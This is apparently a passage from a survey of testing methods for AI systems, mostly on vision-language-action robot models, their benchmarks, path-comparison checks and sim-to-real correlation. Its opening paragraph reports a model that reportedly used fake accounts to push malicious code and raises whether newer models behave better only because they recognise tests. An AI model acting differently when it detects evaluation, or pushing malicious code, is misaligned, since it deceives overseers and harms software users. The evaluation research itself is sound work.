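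That leaves two explanations for the improvement, better training and better recognition of tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More realistic scenarios could help to tell them apart. If the newer models still refrained from attacking in exercises that they didn't recognise, even when questioned afterwards, as tests of conduct, better training would be the more likely explanation.

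## Robots that combine images, language and action

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot. It receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the Pepsi can", and outputs movements. One network therefore does the work of an image classifier, a language model and a control policy, and testers have borrowed methods for testing all three.

### From an instruction to a movement

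Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *VLATest*, describe how a typical model works:

1. It converts the instruction and the first camera image into tokens.
2. A transformer uses these to predict action tokens, which the model converts into seven numbers: three for moving the robot's hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper.
3. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats until the robot completes the task or runs out of steps.

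Some newer models plan many movements at once. One of them, π0.5, refines random noise into a series of movements, so two runs from the same scene can follow different paths.

The usual oracle is a program that checks the simulated scene. To pass a pick-up task, for example, the robot must hold the right object at least 2 centimetres up for five consecutive frames. Each task needs its own check, and none of them judges how the robot moved. Tests of these models therefore combine borrowed parts with new ones:

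| Part of the test | Origin | What changes for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the lighting or camera angle | Image classifiers | The tester compares whole runs instead of labels |
| Reword the instruction | Language models | The robot should do the same thing, not give an equivalent answer |
| Move or add objects | Control policies | The objects also have to match the instruction |
| Check the final scene | Control policies and language-model agents | Each task needs its own conditions |
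| Compare two paths within a tolerance | New for these robots | Small differences in movement are acceptable |
| Check each step, in any valid order | New for these robots | Different sequences can be correct |

### Random scenes

VLATest generates scenes with ten operators. Three set the type, position and orientation of the target object. Four set the number of other objects on the table and their types, positions and orientations. The last three set the brightness and the camera's position and orientation. The tool rejects impossible tasks, such as putting an apple inside a drink can. Wang and colleagues call it a fuzzer, but it draws each scene at random, without using earlier results.

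They generated 18,604 scenes and tested seven models released between 2022 and 2024: three versions of RT-1, RT-1-X, two versions of Octo, and OpenVLA-7b. On average, the models succeeded in 12.8 per cent of scenes when picking up an object, 6.0 per cent when moving one object near another, 1.2 per cent when putting one on top of another and 0.5 per cent when putting one inside another. Changing the conditions made them worse:

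| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Four extra objects instead of none | Pick-up success fell from 17.3% to 8.3% |
| Light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer | Models passed 61.3% of the scenes they had passed before |
| Camera moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 5 degrees | Models passed 34.0% of the scenes they had passed before |
| Objects absent from the training data | Pick-up success fell from 12.8% to 3.3% |
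| Reworded instructions | Pick-up success fell from 12.8% to 8.6% |

The camera result shows that a check borrowed from image classifiers can be harder for a robot to pass. A classifier only has to recognise the can from a slightly different angle, but a robot has to work out where the can is relative to its hand. If a camera one metre from the can turns by 5 degrees, the can shifts in the image as if it had moved about 9 centimetres.

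The lighting and camera figures may overstate how much these changes hurt performance, because Wang and colleagues re-ran only scenes that a model had already passed. A model that passes a scene half the time will fail about half of its reruns even if nothing changes. Rerunning the same scenes unchanged would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

Wang and colleagues considered neuron coverage too demanding to compute for models of this size, so they measured how much of the table the target objects occupied across the test scenes. A hundred scenes covered about 64 per cent of the table, and 1,000 covered all of it. This measure is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show whether the tests tried each position with different lighting or camera angles.

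### Searching for harder scenes

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, added the feedback that VLATest lacks. After each run, their tool retrains a small model that predicts failure from the object's type, position and orientation. It then chooses a scene that is likely to fail and differs from earlier ones. They compared this with random testing and with a search that only spreads the tests out, using pick-up tasks in a simulator:

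| Model | Random | Spread out | Best guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% failed | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA-7b | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Variety alone barely helped, and random testing was enough for a model as weak as OpenVLA-7b. Kanwal and colleagues describe the GR00T result as a drop in success from 64.4 to 34.7 per cent, but the second figure applies only to scenes chosen because they looked difficult. The failures also covered only slightly more of the table (83.0 per cent, up from 78.2), so many of the extra failures probably repeat known weaknesses.

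Another generator, *VLAMotor* (2026), found more failures than VLATest with the same number of tests. That comparison used OpenVLA and RT-1, which already failed most of VLATest's random scenes.

### Comparing paths

*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* compares the robot's path before and after a change, so the same relations work for different tasks:

| Change | Expected effect on the path |
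|---|---|
| Replace "pick" with "grab" | None |
| Add an object 10 cm from the target | None |
| Change the brightness slightly | None |
| Replace "pick the apple" with "don't pick the apple" | A clear change, or no movement at all |
| Move the target | A change roughly in proportion |

To measure the difference between two paths, the researchers used the Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, neither ever turning back. The distance is the length of the shortest lead that lets both reach the end. For a target that moves by Δp, the distance d between the paths should satisfy

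α‖Δp‖ ≤ d ≤ β‖Δp‖.

With α = 0.5 and β = 2, for example, moving the target 10 centimetres should change the path by 5 to 20 centimetres.

The study tested five models on two simulated robots and four tasks. It started from 1,864 runs that had passed the task's own check and applied all five changes to each, giving 9,320 pairs. The task check also judged every changed run, so the two verdicts can be compared:

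| Tolerance | Both found a failure | Path comparison only | Task check only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,655 | 3,527 | 640 | 1,498 |
| 0.2 m | 2,519 | 1,991 | 1,776 | 3,034 |
| 0.3 m | 1,418 | 882 | 2,877 | 4,143 |

The verdicts agree in 55 to 60 per cent of pairs. Two unrelated checks with the same failure rates would agree in about 48 to 52 per cent, so knowing one verdict is little help in predicting the other.

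The number of violations depends mainly on the tolerance. The researchers set the three tolerances near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. For relations that require no change, this implies violation rates of about 80, 50 and 20 per cent. The actual rates across all five relations were similar, at 77, 48 and 25 per cent, so they mainly reflect the choice of tolerances and can't be read as the models' error rates.

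Two checks with low agreement can still be useful together if they detect different problems. Two experts examined 192 failures, half from each method. The task check mostly found unfinished tasks and actions in the wrong order, while the path comparison also found inefficient routes, unstable movements and collisions. Adding an irrelevant object caused the most violations in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, even at the loosest tolerance.

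But a different path isn't necessarily worse. A robot can reach an apple from the left or the right, and a model that starts from random noise may do either. The negation relation has the opposite weakness, since a robot that picks up the apple by a very different route would satisfy it.

### Checking the steps and the quality of movement

If a test checks only the final scene, a robot can pass by accident. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that dropped an object beside a cabinet and then pushed it inside by closing the door. MANGO uses several AI models to write a separate check for each step of a task. For example, if the task is to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket, the robot can start with either item but has to pick up each one before placing it.

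On ten long tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, the generated checks caught all 474 failures that the benchmark's own checks found. They rejected only 8 of the 316 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, and identified the failed step in all 96 failures that the researchers inspected. They were less reliable for a humanoid robot, identifying the right step in only 4 of 10 failures on one task. Valle and colleagues treated the benchmark's results as correct, so a step check that rightly rejected an accidental success would have counted as wrong.

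Similar success rates can also hide differences in movement. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent models on one group of LIBERO tasks with the camera angle changed. π0.5 succeeded in 69.7 per cent of runs and VLANeXt in 68.0 per cent. Compared with normal conditions, successful runs by π0.5 typically took 22.5 per cent longer and involved 37.8 per cent more opening and closing of the gripper. For VLANeXt, the increases were 4.2 and 2.5 per cent.

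Moving the camera doesn't lengthen the physical task, so the extra movement comes from the model. In one run that the benchmark counted as an ordinary success, π0.5 dropped a bowl and picked it up again.

### Failures that appear only in combination

The best models now succeed in nearly 100 per cent of standard LIBERO tasks, according to *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces more than 2,000 scenarios to test whether robots can recover from a failed attempt. A model can also score well on familiar scenes while ignoring its instructions. On another benchmark, where the scene alone usually revealed what to do, a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for one trained with them (*LangForce*, 2026).

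This makes paraphrase tests hard to interpret, because a model that ignores its instructions will move the same way however they are worded. *LangGap* (2026) argues that small drops in performance under rewording can indicate inattention rather than robustness, and its benchmark gives different instructions for the same scene. Models may also follow only part of an instruction. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that they have difficulty with directions about how to perform a task, rather than which task to perform.

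Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of six models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

The researchers then looked at which parts of the image π0.5 linked most strongly to the object's name, and found that these links followed the object to its new place. To see whether this information affected the arm, they blocked one connection at a time. They also used a stricter count that left out reaches to places the model might have known from other tasks:

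| Connection blocked | Runs that reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| From the instruction to the movement through the image | 0 |
| Directly from the instruction to the movement | 64 |

The model was therefore locating the object and using its position, but the direct connection often steered the arm back to the object's usual position. When the object was in that position, the arm still reached it in 199 of 200 runs with the direct connection blocked.

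Testing the image or language part alone would miss this failure. An image test would show that π0.5 can locate the moved object. A language test that named a different object would show that the arm changed direction, as it should, although it usually went to that object's old place. Moving the target and checking where the arm goes reveals the problem.

### Simulated and physical robots

Most of these tests ran in simulators. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real robot arm, using five recent models and nine tabletop tasks. The comparison covered 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The table shows how well each simulator's ranking of the models matched the real ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

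| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as blur or lighting | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout of the objects | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | Not tested | 0.7 |

With only five models, a random order would score at least 0.7 about 12 per cent of the time, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Better evidence for REALM comes from comparing how much each type of change hurt the models. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most harm, followed by new layouts, reworded instructions and then changes in appearance. REALM was the only simulator to give the same order.

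Training the models briefly in REALM, with ten demonstrations per task, raised the simulator's average rank correlation with real runs from 0.70 to 0.875. With 20 demonstrations, the simulator became worse than before at showing which changes did the most harm. The researchers found that ten worked best by comparing results with the same real runs, so the improvement needs to be checked on new runs.

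Other comparisons found closer matches. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated results for picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026), a simulator that is itself a neural network, reached a correlation of 0.989 across eight models. A high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent error. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulator ranked three models correctly on both tasks, but most of its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low.

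A model can also behave differently in simulation and on a real robot even when its success rates are similar. In *X2Real* (2026), one model put a spoon into a bowl in 100 per cent of real runs and 80 per cent of simulated ones, but behaved differently in the two settings. The real robot moved the bowl smoothly to the centre of the table and placed the spoon on the first try.
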